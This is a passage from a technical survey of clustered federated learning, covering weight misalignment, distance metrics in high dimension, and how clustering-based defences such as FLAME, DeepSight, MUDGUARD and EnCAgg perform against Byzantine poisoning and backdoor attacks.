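A more direct test is to find the reordering that best aligns the clients' units. *$C^2M^3$* (2024), which develops a method for merging networks, tried this in a preliminary experiment with ten clients training one small architecture on CIFAR-10. When the clients started from the same model, the best reordering left every unit in place. When they started from different models, reordering before averaging clearly improved accuracy, and it helped more when clients trained for longer.

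Strongly non-IID data may still cause some misalignment. Li, Xu and colleagues shuffled units during training on nearly IID CIFAR-10 data until accuracy fell to the level they had seen with strong label skew. They had to shuffle about 3.8% of each client's units. This figure probably overestimates the misalignment caused by label skew, because skew also reduces accuracy in other ways.

*Mechanistic Evidence for Preserved-but-Misaligned Representations in Non-IID FedAvg* (2025) measured which hidden units clients use to recognise each class. Ten clients started each round from the same model, and the overlap between two clients was the number of units both used divided by the number either used. On CIFAR-10, the overlap was about 0.80 with IID data and 0.45 with extreme label skew. A client's own units overlapped by about 0.90 from round to round, so the differences between clients were not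 just noise. This is encouraging for weight-based clustering when clients' data differ strongly. Most of the experiments used networks with 99.9% of their weights removed, though ordinary networks showed the same pattern.

In some clustering methods, clients don't all start training from the same model. Once IFCA has separate models for its clusters, clients in different clusters start each round from different models. In the three-stage algorithm, clients train to completion before any clustering. Training this way is harmless for the convex losses in the algorithm's proofs, but with neural networks, clients that started from different random weights could end up with very different weights even if their data is identical.

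### Unequal amounts of training

Starting all clients from the same weights does not help when some train for longer than others. If all clients make the same number of passes over their data, a client with ten times as many examples as another takes ten times as many steps.

Suppose the model is a single number that starts at 0, and each step covers a tenth of the remaining distance to a client's optimum. Two clients have the same data, with an optimum of 10. One takes 5 steps and reaches 4.10, and the other takes 50 and reaches 9.95. A third client has different data, with an optimum of 4, and reaches 3.98 after 50 steps. The first client is 0.12 from the client with different data and 5.85 from the one with the same data.

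*Opinion Dynamics-based Coalition Formation* suggests cosine similarity for such cases because it ignores the length of an update. This works if clients move in a straight line towards their optimum, but most losses are steeper in some directions than in others, so the path usually curves. Let the optimum be $(10,10)$, and let each step cover 10% of the remaining distance in the first coordinate but only 1% in the second. The update is $(4.10,0.49)$ after 5 steps and $(10.00,9.93)$ after 500. The cosine similarity of the two updates is 0.79, although they come from the same data and starting point. Requiring every client to take the same number of steps would remove this difference.

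### Distances in high dimension

Even with equal training, noise can hide the differences between clusters when a model has many parameters. Suppose each client's vector is its cluster's centre plus independent Gaussian noise of variance $s^2$ in each of $d$ coordinates. The average squared distance between two clients is $2ds^2$ if they share a cluster and $2ds^2+\Delta^2$ if they do not, where $\Delta$ is the distance between the two clusters' centres. Within a cluster, the squared distance between pairs has a standard deviation of $s^2\sqrt{8d}$. The table uses $s=1$ and $\Delta=10$.

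| Parameters $d$ | Typical distance, same cluster | Typical distance, different clusters | Gap in squared distance | Standard deviation of squared distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4.5 | 11.0 | 100 | 9 |
| 10,000 | 141.4 | 141.8 | 100 | 283 |
| 1,000,000 | 1,414.2 | 1,414.2 | 100 | 2,828 |

With 10 parameters, the gap is far larger than the random variation. With 10,000, it is smaller than the random variation, so the distance between two clients is a poor guide to whether they belong together. With a million, $\Delta$ must be about 53 for the gap to equal one standard deviation. If a difference in data shifts every parameter slightly, $\Delta^2$ grows in proportion to $d$ and the clusters remain distinguishable, but if it affects only a few parameters, noise in the others can hide it.

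Starting all clients from the same model removes the random differences between their initial weights, a large source of noise, but not the noise from training on different samples.

Cosine similarity does not solve the problem either. *Flexible Clustered Federated Learning for Client-Level Data Distribution Shift* (2021) prefers it in high dimensions because its expected value stays constant as $d$ grows and its variance shrinks as $1/d$. But if the cluster-dependent part of the update has a fixed length of 10 and $d=10{,}000$, two clients in the same cluster have an expected similarity of about 0.01, and the random variation is also about 0.01.

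Reducing the number of dimensions before clustering can remove some of the noise. That paper's method, FlexCFL, does this, and so does *FedAC* (2024). In *FedAC*'s measurements, cosine similarity between the reduced models closely followed the differences between clients' data, while Euclidean distance between models followed them poorly.

*Clustered Federated Learning via Embedding Distributions* (Zhang, Williams and Toni, 2025) compared many clustering methods and gave each one the correct number of clusters. Two of its tasks divided 40 clients into four groups by rotating the images. The third, PACS, had 18 clients holding photographs, art, cartoons or sketches. The table shows adjusted Rand scores for some of the methods.

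| Method | Clusters by | Rotated MNIST, small network | Rotated CIFAR-10, ResNet18 | PACS, ResNet18 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FedClust | Parameters | 1.00 | −0.01 | 1.00 |
| FeSEM | Parameters | 0.34 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| FlexCFL | Gradients | 1.00 | 0.01 | 1.00 |
| CFLGP | Gradients | 1.00 | −0.01 | 1.00 |
| IFCA | Loss | 0.80 | 0.44 | 0.69 |

On rotated CIFAR-10, the methods based on parameters or gradients did no better than random grouping. FedClust's average accuracy was 75.0%, much worse than the 90.1% of a single global model with no clustering, and the correct clusters gave 94.8%. Zhang and colleagues suspect the high dimension, since ResNet18 has millions of parameters. But three of these methods recovered the groups in PACS perfectly with the same network, so the number of parameters cannot be the whole explanation, and the kind of difference between the clients must matter too. IFCA,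 which clusters by loss, did better than the other methods on rotated CIFAR-10 but worse than three of them on the other two tasks, so neither kind of clustering was reliably better.

### The same vector from an honest and a Byzantine client

Better metrics could fix many of these failures, but no metric can distinguish two clients that send the same thing. In the earlier example with five clients, the honest client with a rare label sent 6, and a Byzantine client could also send 6. If the server has probability $p$ of rejecting a client that sends 6, it wrongly rejects the honest client with probability $p$ and wrongly accepts the Byzantine one with probability $1-p$, so the two error rates add up to 1 whatever the metric.

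Proof that a client followed the training procedure would not show whether it is an attacker, because an attacker can train honestly on false data. For example, when the model estimates a mean, an attacker that wants to send 6 can fill its dataset with sixes. *An Equivalence Between Data Poisoning and Byzantine Gradient Attacks* (2022) shows more generally that attackers can achieve the effect of arbitrary gradients by choosing false data in personalised federated learning systems that meet certain learning guarantees. To tell the two clients apart, the server needs outside information, such as a trusted dataset that includes the rare label.

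The ambiguity is smaller when honest clients are similar. *Optimal Byzantine-resilient Federated Learning with User-level Differential Privacy* (2026) identifies differences between honest clients as the reason Byzantine robustness is fundamentally hard.

When as many as half the clients may be Byzantine, the server cannot guarantee a good model. In the *Equivalence* paper's proof, half the clients prefer the value −1 and half prefer +1, and the server's answer must be within 0.5 of the value the honest half prefers. The server sees the same data whichever half is honest, and no number is within 0.5 of both values.

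With clustering, the server can give each half its own model, so the honest half gets the right model even though the server cannot tell which half that is. The server therefore has no basis for removing either half.

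## Experiments that cluster weights and updates to find malicious clients

Defences that cluster updates have stopped many attacks in experiments, but often something other than the clustering stopped them. Several of these defences also shorten large updates or add noise, which can protect a model even when attackers and honest clients are in the same cluster. Good final accuracy is therefore weak evidence that the clustering worked. Counting the attackers and honest clients that the server discards gives better evidence, but only some studies did this.

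### Splitting the clients in two by angle

In 2020, Sattler and colleagues turned the splitting method of *Clustered Federated Learning* into a defence that treats the largest group as honest and the smaller groups as Byzantine. Li and colleagues tested the two-group version, which uses hierarchical clustering to regroup the clients by angle each round and averages only the larger group.

The original theory does not cover this use. It shows that angles reveal the clients' distributions once a joint model has converged, whereas the defence relies on angles from the first round. The defence also discards at least one client per round even if nobody attacks. However, it regroups clients every round, which avoids the permanent mistakes of recursive splitting.

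Li and colleagues used 20 clients, five of them Byzantine, on MNIST and CIFAR-10. The non-IID data had strongly skewed labels (a Dirichlet distribution with parameter 0.1). Clients sent either single gradients or the result of 50 local steps. The attackers added random noise, reversed the signs of their gradients, or flipped their labels. They also used "A Little Is Enough" (ALIE), which hides a small shift within the natural variation of honest updates, and two strengths of inner product manipulation (IPM), which sends a negative multiple of the honest average.

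That makes 24 attack runs on IID data and 24 on non-IID data. The table shows the number of runs in which a rule's accuracy stayed within five percentage points of its accuracy without attackers.

| Rule | IID data, out of 24 | Non-IID data, out of 24 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain mean | 10 | 6 |
| Trimmed mean | 13 | 4 |
| Larger group by angle | 12 | 7 |
| Larger group by angle, with clipping | 21 | 6 |

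Clustering by angle alone was barely better than the plain mean. It failed against noise and the stronger IPM attack in every setting. On IID CIFAR-10 with local steps, a single attacker among the 20 clients was enough to make it fail. Its clearest success was against ALIE on IID CIFAR-10 with single gradients, where it reached 77.48% accuracy and the next best rule reached 38.81%.

The two IPM attacks suggest that the grouping was unreliable. If $\bar u$ is the honest average, the five attackers each send $-\varepsilon\bar u$, and the mean of all 20 updates is

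$$\frac{15\bar u-5\varepsilon\bar u}{20}=(0.75-0.25\,\varepsilon)\,\bar u$$

With $\varepsilon=0.5$ the mean update is $0.625\bar u$, so the model still moves in the right direction, but more slowly. With $\varepsilon=100$ it is $-24.25\bar u$, which wrecks the model. The attackers' direction is the same for both values, so clustering by angle produces the same groups for any given set of honest updates. If clustering had excluded the attackers in every round, their strength would not have mattered. On IID CIFAR-10 with local steps, clustering reached 77.74% accuracy under the weak attack and 10% under the strong one, so the attackers almost certainly got into the larger group at least once. The plain mean, which filters no one, reached 76.18% under the weak attack.

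Li and colleagues therefore added clipping. Before clustering, the server shortens any update longer than the median length of all updates so far. Clipping leaves the updates' directions unchanged, so it cannot improve the grouping of a given set of updates, but it limits the damage when the grouping fails. Suppose 15 honest updates are nearly parallel and equally long, and five malicious updates, clipped to the same length, point the opposite way. The average of all 20 still points in the right direction, at half the length of an honest update. Clipping alone might explain much of the improvement on IID data, but they did not test the same clipping without clustering.

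Under ALIE, clipping reduced the accuracy of clustering on IID data from 77.48% to 10%. This may be because ALIE updates tend to be shorter than noisy honest gradients, so clipping mainly shortens the honest ones. With larger training batches, which reduce that noise, the clipped version was the only rule to reach an acceptable accuracy. Against flipped labels on IID CIFAR-10 with local steps, the clipped version reached 63.07%, compared with 69.45% for the plain mean.

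On non-IID data, the clipped version withstood no more attacks than the plain mean, although it often lost less accuracy. With local steps on CIFAR-10, it reached 48.55% accuracy under noise, while the plain mean fell to 10%. Against reversed signs it reached only 24.31%, about half the accuracy of the median (48.60%) and the trimmed mean (47.95%).

The study measured the final model's accuracy, not which clients were in each group, but it also compared the angles between honest updates when nobody attacked. With IID data and 50 local steps, the updates were almost parallel, which makes an attacker easy to spot. They were less similar on non-IID data. Single gradients varied so widely that many honest pairs had negative similarity even with IID data.

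### FLAME's majority cluster

Nguyen, Rieger and colleagues (2021) argued in *FLAME* against splitting clients into a fixed number of groups, because an attacker can have some clients send random models as decoys. K-means with two clusters may then isolate the decoys and leave the other malicious clients among the honest ones.

FLAME uses HDBSCAN, a variant of DBSCAN that adapts its distance threshold to the density of each cluster. It sets the minimum cluster size to just over half the clients, so the algorithm finds one majority cluster and labels everyone else an outlier. It can therefore discard attackers with different backdoors even if their updates don't resemble one another. The server then clips the remaining updates to the median length, averages them and adds a little random noise to the result.

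FLAME measures cosine distance because scaling an update does not change its angle. However, the published formula and pseudocode compare whole models instead of updates. A whole model's angle also depends on the model the client started from, so it can change when an attacker scales an update.

The main attack tested was constrain-and-scale, in which an attacker trains a backdoored model to stay close to honest ones and then enlarges the update. The datasets were Reddit posts for word prediction, CIFAR-10, and network traffic from household devices for detecting malware. FLAME reduced the backdoor's success rate to zero on all three. On CIFAR-10, with 20 attackers among 100 clients, the success rate without a defence was 81.9%. Ordinary accuracy was 91.9% with FLAME, compared with 92.2% without an attack. The coordinate-wise median also removed all three backdoors, but its accuracy on CIFAR-10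 was only 50.1%.

FLAME reduced accuracy more against other attacks on CIFAR-10. Against an edge-case backdoor, which uses rare inputs as the trigger, it reduced the attack's success rate from 42.8% to 4.0%, but accuracy on ordinary inputs fell from 84.3% to 79.3%.

### DeepSight's vote within each cluster

Rieger, Nguyen and colleagues (2022), in *DeepSight*, tried to keep honest clients with unusual data by grouping clients with similar training data and then judging each group by whether its data look like a backdoor. The method compares clients in three ways:

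- The first is the cosine distance between their changes to the output layer's biases.
- The second is how much each output neuron changed. Neurons for frequent labels change more, so the pattern gives a rough estimate of the client's label frequencies.
- The third is how the client's model changes the global model's predictions on 20,000 random inputs. The inputs need not be real data because the server compares only the changes.

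The server uses HDBSCAN to cluster the clients separately by each measure, repeating the clustering for the third measure with three sets of random inputs. For each clustering, it sets the distance between two clients to 0 if they are in the same cluster and 1 if they are not. It then averages these distances across the clusterings and runs HDBSCAN once more on the averages. An attacker who appears benign by one measure may still differ from benign clients by the others.

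A separate test flags a client as suspicious if its training labels appear too concentrated. Let $E_i$ be the total change in output neuron $i$'s weights and bias. With ten possible labels, the server counts the neurons for which $E_i^2$ exceeds a tenth of the largest $E_i^2$. If one client's changes all lie between 5 and 10, their squares lie between 25 and 100, so all ten neurons are counted. If another client has one change of 10 and nine of 2, the squares are 100 and 4, so only one neuron is counted. The server flags a client if its count is at most half the median count.

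The server then decides by vote whether to keep each group. It discards a group if at least a third of its members are suspicious, so four suspicious clients are enough to remove a group of 12. It clips and averages the remaining groups. In the last round, each group also gets its own model, so an attacker that escaped the vote mostly harms its own group.

An honest client with unusual but varied labels can pass this test, which is an advantage over FLAME, but one that holds mostly one label still looks like an attacker. If no similar clients share its group, no other client can outvote its label.

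### How many honest clients the server discarded

Rieger and colleagues compared DeepSight with other defences on Reddit posts, which are naturally non-IID, and on traffic from a smart weather station, which is partly IID. In each test the server received 100 models, including 10 malicious ones for Reddit and 25 for the weather station. Auror is an older defence that uses k-means with two clusters, and FLGuard is an earlier version of FLAME. The counts below follow from the published percentages.

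| Method | Reddit: attackers discarded, of 10 | Reddit: honest discarded, of 90 | Traffic: attackers discarded, of 25 | Traffic: honest discarded, of 75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Krum | 9 | 90 | 24 | 75 |
| Auror | 0 | 0 | 0 | 16 |
| FLGuard | 10 | 39 | 25 | 17 |
| DeepSight | 10 | 0 | 25 | 0 |

DeepSight made no mistakes in either test. The one model that Krum kept was malicious both times. FLGuard caught every attacker but also discarded 39 of the honest Reddit users (43%). It could not have discarded any more clients, because the majority cluster must contain at least 51 of the 100. Accuracy fell only from 22.6% to 21.7%, so accuracy alone would not have revealed that so many honest clients were lost.

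Nguyen and colleagues published similar figures for FLAME itself. Of the models it discarded, 22.2% were malicious on Reddit data and 59.5% on device traffic data. The paper calls this the "true positive rate", a term that normally means the share of attackers caught. The traffic test had 25 attackers, so 59.5% corresponds to 42 discarded models. In a test with 40 attackers, the figure was 95.2%, which also corresponds to 42. The number of honest clients discarded fell from 17 to 2, apparently because more attackers were present to make up the 42.

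FLAME's clustering did much worse on CIFAR-10. Only 23.8% of the discarded models were malicious, and 13.8% of the accepted ones were. Discarding models at random would have given about 20% for both. The paper attributes another defence's perfect filtering on this dataset to the data being IID, so differences between honest clients are probably not the explanation. (Elsewhere it describes its image data as non-IID.)

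These figures all measure how well the server detected attackers. They do not measure whether the clustering grouped honest clients with others that had similar data, as DeepSight assumes. A direct test of that assumption would compare the groups with the clients' known data distributions.

DeepSight's perfect score depended on a strong attack as well. On the traffic data, half of each attacker's training examples were malicious. When Rieger and colleagues reduced this to 8% or 10%, DeepSight missed 6 of the 25 attackers, which it had grouped with honest clients. At 5% it missed all 25. The backdoor still failed every time because clipping limited the effect of these weaker updates.

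### What clipping and noise contributed

Nguyen and colleagues measured how much noise FLAME needs to remove a backdoor, using device traffic with 40 attackers among 100 clients. With noise alone, the standard deviation had to be 0.10, which reduced ordinary accuracy to 54.2%. Clustering first reduced the required standard deviation to 0.01, but accuracy was still only 80.5%. Adding clipping raised accuracy to 100%.

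On strongly non-IID data, FLAME relied more on its steps other than clustering. Nguyen and colleagues divided CIFAR-10 clients into ten groups and varied the share of images that each group drew from one assigned class. When the share was low, FLAME accepted only honest models. When it was very high, the clustering failed to detect the malicious models, but the backdoor's success rate stayed at zero. Accuracy fell only from 91.9% at a share of 60% to 91.0% at 100%. However, these figures come from a single round near the end of training, when losing honest updates has little effect, so they don't show how repeatedly excluding honest updates would affect a whole run.

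FLAME also includes a proof that enough noise removes backdoors, but the proof gives little assurance at the settings used. It relies on differential privacy, which limits how much a change in the training data can alter the probability of any result. Apart from a small additive term, the limit is a factor of $e^\varepsilon$. FLAME set $\varepsilon$ between 395 and 4,191, which allows practically any change, so the evidence that this little noise works comes from experiments.

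Rieger and colleagues tested DeepSight's filtering and clipping separately. Attackers tried to teach the model to ignore one or more phases of a malware infection. The table shows the backdoor's success rate in per cent, averaged over nine device types.

| Defence | 1 phase | 2 phases | 3 phases | 4 phases | 13 phases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100.0 | 80.3 | 48.2 | 41.7 | 43.9 |
| Clipping only | 87.5 | 56.2 | 31.2 | 13.9 | 11.5 |
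| Filtering only | 0.0 | 7.4 | 41.5 | 30.4 | 42.9 |
| Both | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 1.1 |

Filtering stopped the simple attack completely but had almost no effect on the most complex one, whose training data looked varied enough to pass as honest. Clipping worked better against the complex attack than the simple one, because a complex backdoor requires a large update. Using both reduced the success rate to about 1% or less in every case, which neither achieved alone.

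### When the largest group is not honest

Attackers can form the largest group without being a majority. Suppose 80 honest clients belong to five equal groups of 16, and 20 attackers send similar updates. A perfect clustering algorithm would find six groups, and the attackers' group would be the largest. With $K$ equal honest groups, the attackers' group is the largest when their share of all clients exceeds $1/(K+1)$, which is also the limit for a trimmed mean after perfect clustering.

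FLAME avoids this mistake by requiring a cluster of at least 51 clients, but no single honest group is that large. The cluster must therefore combine either four honest groups or the attackers and two honest groups, depending on the distances between them. Even if FLAME selects the four honest groups, it excludes a fifth of the honest clients.

The rule can also fail when honest clients far outnumber attackers. On the weather station's traffic, Auror kept all 25 attackers and discarded 16 honest clients. Those 16 evidently differed from the other honest clients more than the attackers did, or in a way that was easier for k-means to find.

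Nguyen and colleagues varied the share of malicious clients from 25% to 60% and found that FLAME worked only below 50%. At exactly 50% it accepted every model, and above that it accepted mostly malicious ones.

Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *EnCAgg*, tested two newer methods that also assume an honest majority. DPFLA uses k-means to split the updates into two groups and keeps the larger one, while FLGuardian clusters each layer of the network separately. The CIFAR-10 test had 20 clients, and the attackers decided at random in each round whether to attack, so the attacker shares in the table are maximums. UA-FedRec is an attack designed for news recommendation. FLTrust does not cluster; it compares updates with one trained on a trusted dataset. The table shows the final accuracy in per cent.

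| Method | 10% attackers, UA-FedRec | 10% attackers, ALIE | 60% attackers, UA-FedRec | 60% attackers, ALIE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain mean | 40.12 | 37.07 | 5.73 | 16.84 |
| DPFLA | 81.40 | 39.53 | 2.59 | 17.07 |
| FLGuardian | 80.02 | 80.38 | 9.12 | 16.56 |
| FLTrust | 80.09 | 56.48 | 79.44 | 20.19 |
| EnCAgg | 81.86 | 81.01 | 81.54 | 80.69 |

Both methods failed when 60% of clients were malicious, as expected. DPFLA's result against ALIE at 10% is more informative, because its accuracy was only about two points above the plain mean's even though 18 of the 20 clients were honest. The two attackers were probably in the larger group most of the time. FLGuardian resisted the same attack, so an honest majority was enough for its clustering method but not for DPFLA's.

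### Separate models for every group

*MUDGUARD* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2022) avoids having to choose an honest group by giving each cluster its own model, built only from its members' updates. If the clustering is right, attackers harm only their own models, even when they outnumber honest clients. DeepSight does something similar, but only in its last round.

MUDGUARD also changes the metric. It calculates the similarity between every pair of updates with an adjusted cosine that takes length into account. It then clusters the clients with DBSCAN, using each client's list of similarities to all the others as input. Two clients are therefore close if they resemble the same clients, even if they don't closely resemble each other.

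An example with ordinary cosine similarity shows why comparing clients' lists of similarities to all clients might help on non-IID data. Suppose any two honest clients have a similarity of only 0.2, any honest client and attacker have a similarity of −0.5, and the attackers are identical. The cosine distance is then 0.8 between two honest clients and 1.5 between an honest client and an attacker, a ratio of about 1.9. With ten clients of each kind, the Euclidean distance between lists is 1.13 for two honest clients and 5.4 for an honest client and an attacker, a ratio of about 4.8. The ratio is larger because each additional client increases the distance between an honest client's list and an attacker's, but not between two honest clients' lists. Like any other metric, this comparison does not help against an attacker whose update closely matches an honest one.

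On MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, MUDGUARD's accuracy under untargeted attacks was on average about 0.8% below that of plain averaging without attackers. Targeted attacks succeeded in 0% to 5% of cases. Wang and colleagues found its clustering more accurate than FLAME's.

Giving each group its own model makes clustering mistakes more harmful to the affected client. An honest client grouped with attackers receives the attackers' model, and an attacker that joins an honest group is not filtered again. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that some honest clients will end up in the wrong group. They expect this more often when clients send only the signs of their gradients, because the adjusted similarity then no longer reflects length.

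MUDGUARD also encrypts the process so that a minority of malicious servers cannot read the updates. For a ResNet-18 network on CIFAR-10, each round took 48 seconds and transferred 5,909 megabytes after optimisation, compared with about 24 seconds and 758 megabytes for ordinary federated learning. A single trusted server could run the clustering without the encryption.

### Known honest clients as a reference

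EnCAgg keeps one global model and identifies the honest group using at least two clients that the server already knows to be honest. The server projects all gradients onto the two directions in which they vary most and runs DBSCAN on the result. The clustering radius is the 20th percentile of the distances between known honest clients, and the server keeps the group that contains the pair at that distance. If DBSCAN labels the pair as noise, the server takes the nearest group instead.

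DBSCAN can link distant points through a chain of close neighbours, so attackers could form a chain that starts at the edge of the honest group. To prevent this, the server keeps only members within three radii of a known honest client. It then tries to recover honest clients that DBSCAN labelled as noise. A small neural network generates artificial points around the group's edge, and a second run of DBSCAN adds any client that these points connect to the group. Removing this recovery step lowered the scores on MIND, a news recommendation dataset, by only about 0.1 points, while removing the projection lowered them by about 0.7.

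In the CIFAR-10 tests above, accuracy barely changed as the share of attackers rose from 10% to 60%. On MIND, with 50 clients, Zhang and colleagues raised the share from 5% to 80%, and the area under the curve (a measure of ranking quality) fell only from 65.25 to 62.34.

The known honest clients may explain much of EnCAgg's results. The seven rival methods had no access to them, and Zhang and colleagues did not test the obvious alternative of averaging only those clients' updates. If the data were close to IID, that might have worked nearly as well. The comparison also left out FLAME, DeepSight and MUDGUARD, so it doesn't show whether EnCAgg improves on them.

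The projection has a weakness, because an attacker can look honest in its two directions while deviating in all the others. Zhang and colleagues tested this attack on what appears to be MNIST, and the method's accuracy was 97.51% with 10% attackers and 94.67% with 60%. The attack did some damage, but every other method in the test fell below 77% with 60% attackers.

EnCAgg relies on the assumption that attackers differ from honest clients more than honest clients differ from one another. Zhang and colleagues do not describe a non-IID split for the image datasets and measure only the final models' performance, so the image tests do little to check this assumption. If honest clients held two very different kinds of data, the directions of greatest variation could reflect that difference instead of the attack. If the server's known honest clients all held one kind, the server would then keep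 their group and discard the other.

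## Experiments that cluster server-measured losses or inferred data distributions

A server with some clean data can run every client's model on it and cluster the losses instead of the raw parameters. A server can also estimate from each client's update which labels the client holds, and group clients by label. In experiments, both approaches stopped attacks that defeated Krum and the median. But clustering by server-measured loss works only if honest clients have similar data, and the experiments with inferred labels don't show how much of the protection comes from the grouping.

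### Clustering losses on a trusted dataset

In the method of Kritharakis and colleagues, clients train as usual and send their models to the server, which measures each model's loss on a trusted dataset. The server runs k-means with two clusters on these losses, starting one centre at the lowest loss and the other at the highest, and averages the models in the low-loss group. The server therefore assigns the groups from its own measurements, whereas IFCA's clients choose their own group and can lie about it.

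They claim that the method works with an honest server and a single honest client, even if the server does not know how many attackers there are. Let $F$ be the true average loss and $F_S$ the loss on the server's dataset, and suppose the two never differ by more than $\delta$. If the server keeps only the model with the lowest $F_S$, the new global model $\Theta'$ satisfies

$$F_S(\Theta')\le\frac{1}{|H|}\sum_{i\in H}F_S(\theta_i)$$

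because the minimum over all clients cannot exceed the average over the honest set $H$. Replacing $F_S$ with $F$ costs at most $\delta$ on each side, so

$$F(\Theta')\le\frac{1}{|H|}\sum_{i\in H}F(\theta_i)+2\delta$$

The attackers' models do not appear on the right-hand side. An attacker's model can be selected only if it does at least as well on the trusted data as every honest model.

Kritharakis and colleagues say that $\delta$ is of order $1/M_S$ for a trusted dataset of $M_S$ examples. This is too optimistic because even for one fixed model, the error of an average over $M_S$ independent examples typically shrinks only as $1/\sqrt{M_S}$. They also state convergence bounds for convex and non-convex losses but omit the proofs.

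A larger problem is that the argument applies to a server that keeps one model, while the algorithm averages a group. For a convex loss, the argument extends to the $K$ models with the lowest losses, provided that at least $K$ clients are honest. The server therefore needs a lower bound on the number of honest clients, as *FedGreed* (Kritharakis, Makris and colleagues, 2025) acknowledges about the earlier method. K-means does not provide this bound. Suppose five honest models have losses near 0.5, four malicious models have losses of 1,000, and a fifth malicious model has a loss of 1,000,000. The centres start at 0.5 and 1,000,000, so the models at 1,000 join the honest group and the server discards only the model at 1,000,000.

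### Results when clients have similar data

The experiments ran for 50 rounds with ten clients holding IID data, and five of the clients were malicious from the 15th round onwards. Each attacker acted alone, flipping its labels, reversing the signs of its updates or adding Gaussian noise. The table shows mean accuracy in per cent after the attack began.

| Rule | CIFAR-10, flipped labels | Fashion-MNIST, flipped labels | MNIST, flipped labels | CIFAR-10, reversed signs | Fashion-MNIST, reversed signs | MNIST, reversed signs |
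|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain mean | 31.78 | 38.16 | 36.71 | 1.94 | 10.00 | 9.77 |
| Median | 33.22 | 35.77 | 41.25 | 2.34 | 10.00 | 9.98 |
| Krum | 60.18 | 43.15 | 48.69 | 59.19 | 86.29 | 97.50 |
| Multi-Krum | 65.06 | 43.11 | 49.82 | 65.46 | 88.75 | 98.26 |
| Loss clustering | 64.90 | 88.67 | 98.41 | 65.48 | 88.90 | 98.41 |

Loss clustering clearly beat Multi-Krum only against flipped labels on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST. In those tests, the five attackers had learned the same wrong labels and sent updates at least as similar to one another as the honest ones were, so the server could identify the honest group by measuring losses on correctly labelled data but not by comparing distances between updates. Against noise, the two methods were within half a percentage point of each other on all three datasets. Without attackers, loss clustering scored at most about 0.3 points below the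 plain mean, even though k-means always discards at least one client unless all the losses are equal.

The rival rules had no trusted data, and their guarantees require an honest majority, which none of these runs had. The trusted dataset was also fairly large. The server split the standard test set in two, which left 4,000 images for scoring on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST and 5,000 on CIFAR-10, roughly as many as each client held. The experiments did not include a model trained only on the server's images, which would have been a useful comparison.

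None of the attacks was a backdoor. A backdoored model that stays accurate on ordinary inputs also has a low loss on clean data, so the server would probably put it in the honest group.

### Honest clients with high losses

With non-IID data, an honest model can have a higher loss than a useless one. Suppose the trusted dataset has ten equally common classes, and an honest client that holds one class sends a model that gives that class a probability of 0.99 on every input and splits the rest equally. Its average loss on the trusted data is

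$$0.1\times(-\ln 0.99)+0.9\times\left(-\ln\tfrac{0.01}{9}\right)\approx 6.1$$

A Byzantine client that sends a model giving every class a probability of 0.1 has a loss of $\ln 10\approx2.3$. The server would rank this useless model first. Averaging the models of honest clients from all ten classes might still produce a good model, but the server cannot tell that from a ranking of individual losses.

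*FedGreed* tests the same signal on non-IID data, without k-means. The server sorts the models by loss, starts with the best and adds the next one to the average as long as the loss of the average keeps falling. A decoy with an enormous loss therefore cannot get other attackers' models into the average. The table shows accuracy in per cent on Fashion-MNIST with three attackers among ten clients. Multi-Krum was given the number of attackers.

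| Rule | Mild label skew, flipped labels | Mild skew, noise | Strong skew, flipped labels | Strong skew, noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain mean | 81.48 | 28.90 | 63.58 | 17.23 |
| Median | 82.26 | 81.64 | 73.01 | 64.83 |
| Multi-Krum | 73.34 | 87.58 | 59.83 | 79.83 |
| FedGreed | 87.31 | 87.72 | 77.78 | 19.39 |

FedGreed was best or nearly best in three of the four settings. In the last, strongly skewed CIFAR-10, its accuracy fell from 50.98% without an attack to 10.15% under noise, which is chance level. On strongly skewed MNIST, however, it kept 95.47% accuracy with three attackers and fell to 14.11% only with eight.

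Kritharakis, Makris and colleagues explain that under extreme skew even the best single client makes little progress on the server's data, and its update can resemble noise. A malicious model may then have the lowest loss. The argument for one honest client still holds, but it guarantees only about the same performance as the average honest client, which is of little use if every honest client performs poorly on its own.

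### Labels missing from the trusted dataset

If the trusted dataset lacks an honest client's labels, the server measures how much the client's model has forgotten about other classes and misses what it has learned about its own. Suppose the trusted data contain classes A and B, and the global model gives the correct class an average probability of about 0.8, for a loss of about 0.22. An honest client that holds only class C trains the model towards C, which lowers the probability of the correct class on A and B to about 0.4 and raises the loss to about 0.92. An attacker teaches the model to label C as A but leaves its predictions on A and B unchanged, so its loss stays at about 0.22, and clustering by loss keeps the attacker and removes the honest client.

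Kritharakis and colleagues did not test this, but there is evidence from methods that use trusted data differently. Shestakov, Aletov and Beznosikov (2026), in *On Johnson-Lindenstrauss Transforms for Byzantine-Robust Optimization*, weight clients by how well their gradients align with a trusted gradient. Their theorem assumes that the trusted gradient $\nabla F_S$ satisfies

$$\|\nabla F_S(w)-\nabla F(w)\|^2\le\eta_0+\eta_1\|\nabla F(w)\|^2,\qquad \eta_1<1$$

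where $F$ is here the average loss over the honest clients. Apart from the effect of compressing the gradients, the bound on the final squared gradient includes the term $2\eta_0/(1-\eta_1)$. More rounds of training do not shrink it, so a trusted dataset that misses part of the clients' data can leave a permanent error.

Small gaps in the trusted data may do little harm. *Divergence-Based Adaptive Aggregation for Byzantine Robust Federated Learning* (2026) describes a method that keeps the part of each update that agrees with the trusted direction instead of scaling the whole update by a trust score. On CIFAR-100, the method beat FLTrust even when its trusted data lacked three of the 100 classes and FLTrust's was complete.

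### Inferring a client's labels from its update

BoBa groups clients by the labels they appear to hold. Wang, Shi and colleagues argue that the losses and weights used by earlier methods reflect the data too poorly, so clients are grouped wrongly and the mistakes carry over into detection. The first version of the paper illustrates this with a diagram in which outlier detection over all clients produces a false positive because one honest client's data distribution is new. The diagram does not measure how often this happens.

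BoBa estimates the labels by summing gradients in the model's last layer. This works because of a property of the usual classification loss. For one example with label $y$, let $h_k$ be the inputs to the last layer, $W_{ck}$ the weight from input $k$ to class $c$, and $p_c$ the probability that the model gives to class $c$. Then

$$\frac{\partial\ell}{\partial W_{ck}}=(p_c-\mathbf 1[y=c])\,h_k$$

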